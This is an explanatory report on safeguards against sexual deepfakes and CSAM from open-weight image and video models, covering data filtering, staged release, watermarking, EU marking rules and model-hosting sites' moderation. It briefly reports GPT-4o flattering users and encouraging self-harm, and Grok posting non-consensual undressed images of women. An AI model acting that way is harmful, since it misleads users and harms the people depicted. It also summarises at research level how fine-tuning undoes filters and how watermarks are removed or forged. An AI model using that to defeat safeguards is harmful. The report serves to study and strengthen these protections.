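Testing a model's responses to ordinary requests can reveal some weaknesses in a hosted service. The developer of a downloadable model also needs to test it after fine-tuning, because altered versions account for much of the abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found none that mentioned such a test. Four mentioned removing sexual or otherwise unsafe material from the training data, usually in less than a paragraph, and only one discussed safety training after that. The researchers read only English-language reports, and some developers work mainly in other languages. They also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, in which the developer said it had done some filtering and testing but not how much.

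Casper and colleagues found similar results in a review that included six image and video models known for their use in deepfakes. Several of these were also on the first list. The reports for two of the six models mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned training or testing for resistance to tampering. Among ten widely downloaded models of other kinds, only OpenAI's language model gpt-oss came with a report on deliberate harmful fine-tuning.

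Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may do more than it publishes, so these surveys measure disclosure, not practice. Black Forest Labs has since disclosed more about its newer image models, including the limits of its tests. Without published tests, outsiders can't tell a model that would take weeks to misuse from one that would take minutes, so they can't credit a developer for being more careful.

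### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can use a staged release to learn about misuse before it gives up control of the model. It first offers the model as a hosted service and watches how people use it. It then lets them fine-tune the hosted model, which shows how well the safeguards withstand modification while the developer can still respond. It publishes the weights only after fixing the problems it finds.

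In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its language model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same for gpt-oss, another of its language models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Kamachee and colleagues also mention an intermediate stage, in which users download some of the model's layers and the company keeps the rest on its server. This works poorly for image generators because a diffusion model removes noise in many steps, and the user's computer would have to exchange data with the server at each one. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion of a model, and that nobody yet knows how much a company would have to hold back to prevent this.

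Staged release has other limits. Someone planning abuse can wait for the download, and a small company or university laboratory may be unable to afford a hosted service. A trial period is useful only if the developer looks for the right problem, as the beta test of Stable Diffusion 1.0 shows. No report in either survey mentioned a staged release.

### Reasons to publish weights, and reasons to hold back

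Nearly all the experiments on image models in this section used versions of Stable Diffusion. The experiments required examining and changing the model's weights, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model. Without open models, the public would know much less about which safeguards fail, and would have to rely on companies' claims for the rest.

Open weights also spread control over the technology. Kamachee and colleagues blame a few open models for much of the abuse, but say this doesn't make open-weight models harmful on balance. A small business can build on such a model without depending on a large company's prices or goodwill. Artists can adapt it to their own work, including lawful nudes that a hosted service might refuse to draw. People can edit family photographs at home without sending them to anyone. Grok's owner has also shown that a company can keep its weights private and still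 behave irresponsibly.

However, a developer can't take back a model once it is published, and the people harmed most never agreed to its release. How much harm another release adds depends on what is already available, and Casper and colleagues regard that question as unsettled. A model no better at making these images than earlier ones probably adds little. One that makes more convincing edits, or runs on cheaper computers, could add a lot, so its developer has a much stronger reason to delay release.

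Developers could publish a model that draws nudity badly and still keep most of the benefits of open release for research, privacy and competition. The main losers would be artists and adults who want sexual images of consenting or invented people. They could train the ability back in, but so could abusers. Safeguards that resisted retraining would stop both groups. Kang and colleagues warn that techniques for resisting retraining could also lock in a bias, or a restriction that users have good reason to remove.

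## Does leaving nudity out of the training data last longer?

An image model trained on very little nudity is much less useful for making sexual images, though it can still learn to make them with further training. Filtering the training data therefore works best against people who neither modify the model nor switch to a different one.

### Missing knowledge and combined knowledge

If nude pictures are left out of the training data, the model learns nothing from them that someone could later unlock, but it may still be able to generate similar pictures. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing data from a model and preventing a certain kind of output. Training a new model without the data fully achieves the first but doesn't guarantee the second. In their example, even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture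 of Spiderman, the model might still draw something that resembles him, because it generalises from the remaining pictures.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on simple pictures of a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. They left some combinations out of the training data, but the models learned to draw them anyway. A model's success at a combination depended on the product of its skills at each part, so one weak skill lowered its success at the whole picture. If a model draws a recognisable person nine times in ten but a realistic nude body only one time in ten, and the two are independent, it will manage both about 9% of the time. The researchers caution that results from such simple pictures may not carry over directly to large commercial models.

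An abusive picture of an adult combines a recognisable person with a nude body, and developers can sensibly leave only the nudity out of the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then couldn't get it to generate people. Few customers would want such a generator. Removing people would also do little to protect someone whose photograph a user uploads for editing, because the photograph supplies the likeness.

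To guard against CSAM, a developer can leave either children or sexual content out of the training data. Child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, and Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow such recommendations. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told users in 2022 that the company could let people generate children or pornography, but not both. The company chose to remove the pornography, and some users accused it of censorship. Black Forest Labs gives a similar reason for filtering out nudity today, saying that users might otherwise combine lawful features into an unlawful image.

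### How much filtering changes the pictures

Commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, therefore trained the same image model repeatedly, changing only the size of the training set and the share of unsafe pictures in it. Each version then drew 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them in response to requests meant to provoke unsafe results. These are the results for the versions trained on about eight million pictures:

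| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the pictures drawn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the unfiltered collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

"Unsafe" covers nine categories here, including violence and weapons, so these rates don't measure nudity alone. But generated nudity and sexual content tracked the training data more closely than the other categories did. Friedrich and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs training images of naked bodies to learn what they look like, whereas whether a scene is hateful or humiliating depends more on context.

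Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality by standard metrics. Ordinary requests produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, no matter how much unsafe material the training data contained, so most users would not notice the filter.

The 16.6% in the top row is harder to explain, because a classifier had removed every picture it rated unsafe. The classifier might have missed some, so the researchers trained another version using only pictures that four different classifiers all rated safe. The unsafe share fell only to 13.6%. They concluded that the model was probably building unsafe pictures from safe ones, much as Okawa and colleagues' models drew shapes that weren't in their training data.

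Later training can also weaken the benefit by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the fully filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, its unsafe share rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The other versions also got worse, most of them by less. The fully filtered model still kept about 70% of its advantage over the one trained on the most unsafe material. Part of the rise may come from the generated pictures becoming more realistic, which could lead classifiers to flag more of them.

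Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which also supplied some of the computing power, so the company had an interest in the results. The study didn't test for NCII, and the researchers warn against using their figures to judge whether a model produces illegal images.

### What happened to a filtered model in use

Stability AI used an automated filter to remove adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, three months after version 1.0. Anyone could still download version 1, so users could choose the unfiltered model instead.

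Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai, the model-sharing site, for explicit images and models based on each version:

| Found on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | How many times larger for 1.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for images tagged as explicit | At least 179,345 | 128 | About 1,400 |
| Explicit models | 37,075 | 186 | About 200 |
| Explicit models for each non-explicit one | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5 |

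The first figure is a minimum, because one of the searches reached the site's limit of 100,000 results.

Version 2 was unpopular for every purpose, so the last row is the fairest comparison. Its ratios imply about 76,000 non-explicit models based on version 1 and about 930 based on version 2, roughly an 80-fold difference. Most of the 200-fold gap in explicit models therefore reflects version 2's general unpopularity. Still, the ratio of explicit to non-explicit models was less than half as high for version 2 as for version 1.

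But the ratio could understate the filter's effect if the filter was one reason people avoided version 2. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who said it was, including one who wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce explicit content. Those who left for that reason don't appear in the version 2 figures.

The filter may also have driven users away for reasons unrelated to nudity. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, which made ordinary pictures of people harder to produce. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a less aggressive filter.

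Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part of the system that interprets a request. Meyer reports that changes to how the system encoded and retrieved information, rather than filtering, made it harder to generate celebrities or copy particular artists. Those changes alone would have made version 2 less useful for NCII of famous women. The Civitai figures reflect the combined effect of several changes, and they include all explicit material, whether or not it shows a real person.

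A direct test of the models found a smaller difference. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave versions 1.5 and 2.1 the same 1,334 requests, chosen because they were likely to produce unsafe pictures, and generated ten pictures for each. Most of the requests were sexual, but the study also covered other categories, such as violence. On average, 20.9% of version 1.5's pictures were unsafe, compared with 14.4% of version 2.1's, a drop of about a third. Version 2.1 still sometimes drew nude figures. Version 2.0 had a stricter filter, so it might have done better.

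The filter thus appears to have reduced use of the model far more than its ability to generate nudity. Someone choosing between two free models has little reason to pick the one that is worse at what they want, even if it sometimes works.

### How many attempts it takes

Creţu and colleagues studied how hard it would be for a determined person to get CSAM from a model trained on data that had passed through a filter meant to remove every picture of a child. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. As with CSAM, the model has to combine a child with something it has learned separately.

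They first tried more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, but if 7% of a collection of two billion pictures showed children, it would still miss more than eight million. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

The researchers then trained new models on two filtered collections and asked people to judge the results. To measure difficulty, they assumed that each attempt has the same chance $r$ of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-r)^n$, so the difficulty is the smallest $n$ for which

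$$1-(1-r)^n \geq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of success that the person wants. At 95%, a success rate of 0.2 per attempt means 14 attempts, because 13 give a 94.5% chance of at least one success and 14 give 95.6%. A success rate of 0.02 means 149 attempts. At ten seconds each, 149 attempts would take about 25 minutes, so even a tenfold reduction in the success rate costs a patient person little.

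Creţu and colleagues' filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 22% to 24%. Unfiltered models needed only a few attempts fewer. Filtering also made the children in the successful pictures look seven to eight years older on average.

The full measure is the total time, $t_1 + t_2 n$, where $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model and $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check each of the $n$ pictures. A developer could call a model secure if this total exceeded, for example, 20 years. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so its safety depends mainly on $n$. For an open-weight model, $t_1$ matters more, and Creţu and colleagues argue that altering the model should take about as much effort as training it from scratch.

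No filter in their study came close to that standard. Further training undid most or all of the protection, even in a separate test with a cartoon character that the original model had never seen because it was released after the model's training. That test did show one benefit of complete filtering, since the researchers couldn't get the model to draw the character at all without further training.

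Filtering out children also damaged abilities unrelated to abuse. Models trained on one of the collections became worse at drawing playgrounds, and women in their pictures more often looked painted than photographed. Models trained on either collection made mothers look older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but created others. General measures of picture quality mostly showed no significant change, which suggests that the similar measures in Friedrich and colleagues' study could also have missed damage to particular subjects.

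### Would a larger training set weaken the filter?

Commercial models train on far more pictures than Creţu and colleagues used. The researchers expect filtering to work less well at that scale, because more unwanted pictures would slip through in total and the model would be better at combining what it has learned. In their tests, it took 9 attempts to get an unwanted picture from the model trained on the larger collection and 12 from the model trained on the smaller one.

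Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest instead that the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data matters more than their number. Models trained on one million and eight million pictures produced about the same share of unsafe results when the share of unsafe training pictures was the same. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into the smaller collection instead of the larger one raised the unsafe share of the output from 20.6% to 26.2%.

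This test isolates the effect of size better, because Creţu and colleagues' two collections also differed in the kinds of pictures they contained. But eight million pictures is still far fewer than the billions used commercially, so a 94% detector may or may not do better at full scale than Creţu and colleagues fear.

### Text models have done better

Filtering has lasted much longer in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without documents related to dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times as long as safeguards the researchers added to finished models. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

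The difference may lie in what the model has to learn. Dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach a model the others. Nudity is a single visual subject, closely related to the swimwear and anatomy that a filtered image model has probably seen. This explanation is a guess, and Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful training.

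None of these studies took an image model trained with nudity filtered out and another that had unlearned it, then retrained both on sexual pictures, so it is uncertain whether filtering lasts longer than the best unlearning methods in image models. Filtering does avoid one weakness of unlearning, because a model that never learned to generate nudity can't revert to doing so.

### What users did, and what a determined user could do

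Kamachee and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 2.0 a success for data filtering, while Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Their evidence is compatible because the first group counted what users chose to do and the second measured what a persistent user could achieve.

The formula for repeated attempts shows how the same filter can look strong in one study and weak in the other. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate per attempt from 20% to 2%. A casual user who gives up after three attempts would have a 49% chance of succeeding without the filter and a 6% chance with it. Someone willing to make 149 attempts would be almost certain to succeed without the filter and would still have a 95% chance with it.

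Patience can't explain the whole difference, however. At the success rates Creţu and colleagues measured, even someone who stopped after three attempts would succeed more than half the time. Their requests were carefully designed, so a casual user might do worse, but their filter left much of the model's ability in place.

The studies also used different standards for a successful picture. Creţu and colleagues counted one if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. People on Civitai were choosing a tool to use repeatedly, and probably wanted pictures that looked good. Creţu and colleagues recognise this difference, and argue that filtering should aim to stop a model producing pictures that offenders would find useful, since people may never agree on exactly which pictures count.

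Which result matters more depends on the offender. Creţu and colleagues stress that people seeking CSAM don't have an average user's limits, since they already break the law, use sophisticated tools and may share costs. Some people who make NCII are just as determined. The choices people made on Civitai are a better guide to what casual users will do.

### Is it pointless to protect one model?

If people can still download an unprotected model, they may use that instead. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and their own figures give it some support. Tens of thousands of explicit models based on Stable Diffusion 1.x remained on Civitai after the filtered version came out. Many people who wanted explicit pictures probably kept using the older model, in which case the filtering prevented little abuse at the time.

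Kamachee and colleagues reply that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone, citing the number of teenagers among offenders and the piracy research. A filtered model also produces fewer explicit pictures by accident. They add that keeping these tools out of the mainstream may stop people from seeing them as normal, and that the law can more easily target someone who deliberately removed a safeguard. The last two benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

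How much harm a filter prevents depends on how many people switch to another model and how harmful the pictures they make there are. If a share $s$ of the people it stops switch, and their pictures do $q$ times as much harm, then $s \times q$ of the original harm remains. With invented values of $s = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$, 56% of the harm remains and the filter prevents 44%. The objection that people will just switch models holds completely only if everyone switches and the pictures they make are just as harmful.

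Filtering each new generation of models could leave abusers with increasingly dated substitutes, because a model from 2022 makes less convincing pictures than a current one. Friedrich and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that filtering is limiting nudity. They gave the same requests to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share containing nudity stayed flat, which they consider consistent with developers filtering sexual content in particular. They tested the models as released, not the altered versions that people share.

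One capable model with a weak filter could undo much of this progress. Kamachee and colleagues describe an open-weight video model that people used disproportionately for explicit material, even though its developer reported screening all its training data for sexual content. The developer published too little about its method for outsiders to tell whether the filter missed too much sexual content or people trained the ability back in.

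Early choices can also last, because people build adapters, guides and websites around the first popular model. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as a reason to protect models from the start. Stability AI introduced its filter with Stable Diffusion 2.0, after a community had already formed around the unfiltered predecessor, which helps explain why 2.0 had so little chance of replacing it.

A company that filters nudity out of its training data may also lose users to competitors that don't, including users who only wanted better pictures of clothed people. Stability AI loosened its filter within weeks of complaints about the quality of such pictures. Companies would lose fewer users if their filters were more accurate, or if developers adopted a common standard, because users would then have fewer unfiltered models to switch to.

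## Can watermarks prevent abuse or only help to trace it?

Watermarks can help trace an abusive image, but they don't stop anyone from making one, and they do little to reduce the harm to the person shown. A mark that survives can help police work out which system made the image and sometimes who used it. This only works if the generator adds a mark, and people who run a downloaded model can often switch that step off.

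### Where a mark can sit

Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file, with details such as which company's generator made the picture and when. The company's software calculates a short digest of the picture, then signs the record and digest with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture, the digest no longer matches it.

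One way to hide a signal in the picture itself is to let the generator finish, then slightly alter many pixels in a pattern that encodes a message. *ONRW* (2026) describes the trade-off between making such a mark robust and keeping it invisible. In a common image format, each pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 255, stored as eight bits. Changing the last bit moves the brightness by 1, which is too little to notice but can be erased by ordinary compression, while changing the first bit moves it by 128, which is much harder to erase but easy to see. Practical methods compromise between the two, often by spreading the message across larger features of the picture.

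Developers can also build the signal into the generating process. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes two approaches. In the first, the developer fine-tunes part of the model so that its pictures carry the mark, which leaves no separate marking step to turn off. This takes a lot of computing power, is hard to transfer to models with a different design, and may leave faint traces that reveal the mark. In the second, the software adds a pattern to the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, and the pattern persists as the model removes the noise. This approach is more flexible, but the mark depends on the software that runs the model, not on the weights.

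| Kind of mark | What a detector needs | Effect of a screenshot | Effect of cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The file with its record intact, and a list of trusted signers | Loses the record | Loses the record or breaks its match with the picture, unless the editing program signs a new one |
| Signal added after generation | Decoding software, often with a secret key | Weakens the signal, but often leaves it readable | Removes part of the signal; enough may remain |
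| Signal trained into the model | A decoder built for that mark | Weakens the signal, but often leaves it readable | Removes part of the signal; enough may remain |
| Pattern in the starting noise | The key, and usually a model that can estimate the starting noise | Makes the estimate less accurate | Removes part of the picture and may misalign the pattern |

Metadata is easy to check but also easily lost. Mai and colleagues note that people who make abusive images already strip it routinely. Combining metadata with a hidden signal, as OpenAI does, makes sense because the signal may remain after the metadata is gone.

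### How much damage a mark can take

A detector for hidden signals has to tolerate some errors, because ordinary handling damages the message. Suppose the message has $k$ bits and the detector reports a mark if at least $\tau$ of them are correct. An unmarked picture gives random bits, each with an even chance of being correct, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=\tau}^{k}\binom{k}{i}$$

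A detector that flags any picture matching at least 41 of a watermark's 48 bits would wrongly flag about one in 3.2 million unmarked pictures. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would still get roughly 300 false alarms.

That threshold allows seven wrong bits. If handling a picture flips each bit independently with 10% probability, the detector still finds the mark about 90% of the time. At 25%, it finds the mark only about 6% of the time. A watermark can seem dependable under light editing and fail under somewhat heavier editing, so calling it "robust" means little without describing the damage it was tested against.

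*Luminark* (2026) reports one of the better results. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images, altered in a range of practical ways, and repeated the test 20 times. Their own method was at least 95% accurate at telling marked images from unmarked ones in every setting. This is encouraging for ordinary handling, but a skilled person who keeps trying to remove the mark is a harder test than a list of common alterations. Accuracy also combines missed marks with false alarms, and a large platform can tolerate far more missed marks than false alarms.

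Watermarks do worse when someone edits the image with a generative model. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites several studies in which such editing severely weakened detection, and a 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues that invisible marks in an image's pixels can be removed. Some newer marks are designed to withstand such editing, but the survey describes even the latest key-based patterns in starting noise as having limited robustness. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of how well marks survive, acknowledges that its results could help people evade watermarks as well as design better ones.

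These findings fit the expectation that a watermark won't stop someone determined to remove it. Felten's team reported removing four music watermarks in 2000. None of these findings shows a watermark surviving sustained removal attempts by skilled people.

The evidence on whether a trained-in mark survives fine-tuning is mixed. Among the work Mai and colleagues cite, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported removing the mark from models protected by Stable Signature, a well-known watermarking method, while Zilan Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a mark to withstand fine-tuning. Both results could be true, because they concern different marks, and deliberate removal is a harder test than a hobbyist fine-tuning a model to add a drawing style. A mark that survived only the hobbyist's changes would still be useful, because it would remain in models altered by people who never thought about it.

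### Missing marks and forged ones

If a detector finds no mark, the picture may be an ordinary photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't add marks, or a generated image whose mark was lost through handling or deliberately removed. The detector can't distinguish these cases.

A missing watermark does little to prove that a picture is real. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, that 60% of those come from tools that add marks, and that 80% of the marks survive. A detector with no false alarms would find 240 of the 500 AI pictures. The other 260 would make up about a third of the 760 pictures without a detectable mark. Someone who took the lack of a detectable mark as proof of authenticity could mistake a fake nude image for a real photograph, which would further harm the person shown.

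Somebody can also forge a watermark by putting a system's mark on a picture the system didn't make. This could direct suspicion at the wrong company or user, or help an abuser pass off a real intimate photograph as a fake. A digital signature is very hard to forge without the private key, but it proves only that the holder of the key signed the record. Hidden signals vary in how well they resist forgery, and one that is hard to remove may still be possible to copy. Developers therefore need to test resistance to forgery separately from resistance to removal, and investigators need evidence besides the mark.

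### Why a label doesn't undo the harm

Labels are meant to prevent deception, but an intimate image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In January 2026, for example, Grok publicly posted pictures on X that showed women undressed without their consent, and viewers hardly needed a watermark to know that an AI system had made the pictures.

A label can help, for example when an employer or relative might otherwise believe the picture is real. But it can't make people forget the picture, and it doesn't remove a stranger's sexual interest in it or the victim's fear about who has seen it.

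European law treats deception and nonconsensual intimate imagery as separate harms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe marking and labelling as ways to reduce deception, impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. They add that a label should not affect whether a picture is illegal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a ban on making intimate images without consent, which covers realistic depictions of a person's body even if the surrounding scene is not believable.

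The regulation also lists measures that could prevent such images, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Marking isn't on the list, though the list is open-ended. A mark might deter people who think it will identify them. But on a hosted service, the company can already connect each request to an account, so the mark adds a deterrent only if users expect someone to trace a picture found elsewhere.

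Watermarks are somewhat more useful for finding images on platforms. A platform that keeps and reads them can identify AI-generated pictures automatically, but nearly all of those pictures may be harmless. A nudity classifier could narrow the search to marked sexual images, which moderators could review first. They would still have to find out whether the person shown is real and consented. Perceptual hashes match copies of an image someone has already reported, whether or not it has a watermark.

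### Tying an image to a model or a suspect

Which offence someone committed, if any, can depend on whether they made an abusive image or only downloaded it. Mai and colleagues explain that creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is now an offence in England and Wales, whereas the US federal law of 2025 covers distributing such images but not creating or possessing them.

If police find a watermarked image on a seized device, they can compare the model that the mark identifies with the models, requests and other files there. How much a match proves depends on how common the model is. If the suspect made the image on the device, the mark will almost certainly match a model found there. If the suspect downloaded it, the chance of a match is roughly the share of circulating images made with the model on the device. For a hypothetical model behind 40% of those images, a match is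 about 2.5 times as likely if the suspect made the image as if they downloaded it. For a model behind 1%, it is about 100 times as likely. The mark of a very popular model is therefore weak evidence without something else, such as a saved request or the original photograph.

If the mark belongs to a hosted service, police can trace the image to the company, whose records may identify an account. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, though it can look for marked images shared publicly.

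Some marks could identify the user directly, such as WOUAF, a method named in the survey that builds a mark into the model to trace individual users. A match would then be much stronger evidence, but a company could also trace lawful pictures, including those made by artists, political critics and adults who want to keep their intimate images private. The European Commission says that marking under EU rules concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The EU's marking duty was therefore not meant to identify suspects by itself, though it may give police a starting point.

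Adapters can also hold evidence. Mai and colleagues note that training tools record details in the files they produce, such as the settings used and descriptions of the training pictures. Researchers don't yet know whether those details can reliably link an adapter to a particular guide or community.

### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation gave providers until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before then. Pictures made before 2 August don't need marks. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower of the two applies.

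The Commission's nonbinding guidelines say that providers who add a hidden mark must also make a means of detecting it available to people who may see the content. The marking and detection together have to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as current technology allows. Robustness includes withstanding deliberate attacks as well as common alterations, which is a demanding standard given the test results so far. The guidelines accept "less robust" metadata on its own only in narrow cases, such as a navigation system whose pictures can't leave the vehicle.

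The European Commission has found no single technique that meets the EU AI Act's standards, so providers need several layers, according to law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies comply. This code also generally requires more than one layer of marking, according to law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

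The marking duty has gaps where much of the abuse occurs. It covers complete open-source systems but not models published on their own, although the Commission encourages developers to build marks into those too. The Act does not require platforms that only pass images on to preserve the marks, though the guidelines strongly encourage them to. A separate duty to label deepfakes visibly applies to professional users and exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, even if they post the result on social media. Those people may still face punishment under other laws for the image itself.

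Under EU law, a company that modifies someone else's generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and must mark its output. That includes an operator who turns an open-weight model into a nudification service. But the EU now bans such services, and an operator willing to ignore the ban has little reason to add a mark that would help police trace its images.

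## What can the sites that host models do?

Sites that host models can make an abusive model much harder to find, but they can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Civitai, the main site for sharing altered image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, and its users moved more than 5,000 of them to another large site. The ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to get, although it's unclear how many gave up.

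### Thousands of uploaders and a handful of sites

A few large sites connect people who make altered models with the many more who only use them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight such sites using 99 keywords based on the sites' rules, then used a language model to classify the results based on their descriptions. By the end of May 2026, they had found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one site prohibited or restricted. Civitai hosted about 45% of them, and an archive that lists copies of models from other sites held another 35%.

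Most of these models were not openly advertised for NCII. Three-quarters offered sexual or nude content, but the researchers classed only 935 as meant for depicting real people. They counted each version and copy separately, and their search could miss models whose descriptions hid their purpose.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found far more models of real people by using Civitai's own labels. It counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Including a much smaller number on Hugging Face, the number of models was almost 35,000.

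We can't tell from the downloads how many people used these models or how many images they made, since one person can download many models and each model can produce any number of images. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't run the models, so they judged each one's purpose from its page. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". The second figure may understate how many were meant for nude images, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders had good reason not to advertise them. Some people presumably wanted a model of an actress for harmless fan art, so the 14.9 million downloads can't all be counted as abuse.

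The researchers then labelled 15,349 models by hand, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. All were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, Black Forest Labs' family of models. About 18% of the labelled models on Civitai depicted a real person, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Of the models that depicted real people, 96% were of women.

The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975, while about half of the accounts had uploaded only one. Banning the busiest uploaders would remove many models, but people who post only once would keep adding more. Uploaders had received only about $1,500 in total tips for these models, so ending the tips would probably have changed little.

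### What the rules allowed before the ban

Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but not models that could make them. A model of an actress complied with the rules as long as the sample pictures on its page were not suggestive. Hugging Face had a stricter written policy, which banned content published without the explicit consent of the people shown. Hawkins and colleagues still found nearly 200 models of real people there, and none of the model pages they examined mentioned consent.

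Civitai enforced some other rules more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of children. The company could evidently screen uploads when it considered a rule important. Enforcement across all the sites was less complete. Wang and colleagues later classed 1,105 models as showing minors in sexual contexts, though this category was not limited to photorealistic images.

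Civitai also let users post requests for content and offer rewards in the site's own currency, which cost a dollar per 1,000 units. Other users competed to fulfil each request. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323, about 7%, asked for depictions of real people, disproportionately female celebrities.

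In 24 of the 323 requests, Civitai itself had rated at least one sample picture as adult. That rating also covers graphic violence, so some of the 24 may not have been sexual. But Civitai already had both the rating and the text of each request, and could have compared the two to send these cases to a moderator. Ghosh and colleagues may have missed other cases, because the language model they used would not process very explicit pictures and could check adult-rated requests only by their titles and descriptions.

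### The ban and the copies

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors (the companies that handle card payments), Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people and made such content harder to find, according to *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media.

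In May, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the decision partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

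Civitai's users had started organising to save the models earlier in May, when the company indicated that its rules would have to change. Civitai then gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed anything. The delay was fair to people who might lose legitimate work, but it also gave others time to copy the files. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that these users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

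Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face left some of the models available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Even after it began removing models, others that broke its rules remained available. Hugging Face already had a rule that covered these models, so it could have removed them without writing a new policy.

By 2026, all seven sites with published rules in Wang and colleagues' study, including Civitai and Hugging Face, prohibited or restricted models of real people. The archive published no content rules or procedure for requesting removal.

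### What the ban changed

None of these studies counted models of real people on Civitai before and after the ban using the same method. Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 and Wang and colleagues' later count of 935 are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues' search could miss a model labeled only with an actress's name.

The 5,000 re-uploaded models equal about 15% of the earlier "Celebrity" total, which suggests that the effort to move them to Hugging Face was far from complete. But people had also saved copies elsewhere. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues followed links shared on an anonymous forum and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as explicit. Nearly all the links led to a single archive. Almost every model there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and the original site had deleted 63% of them at least once.

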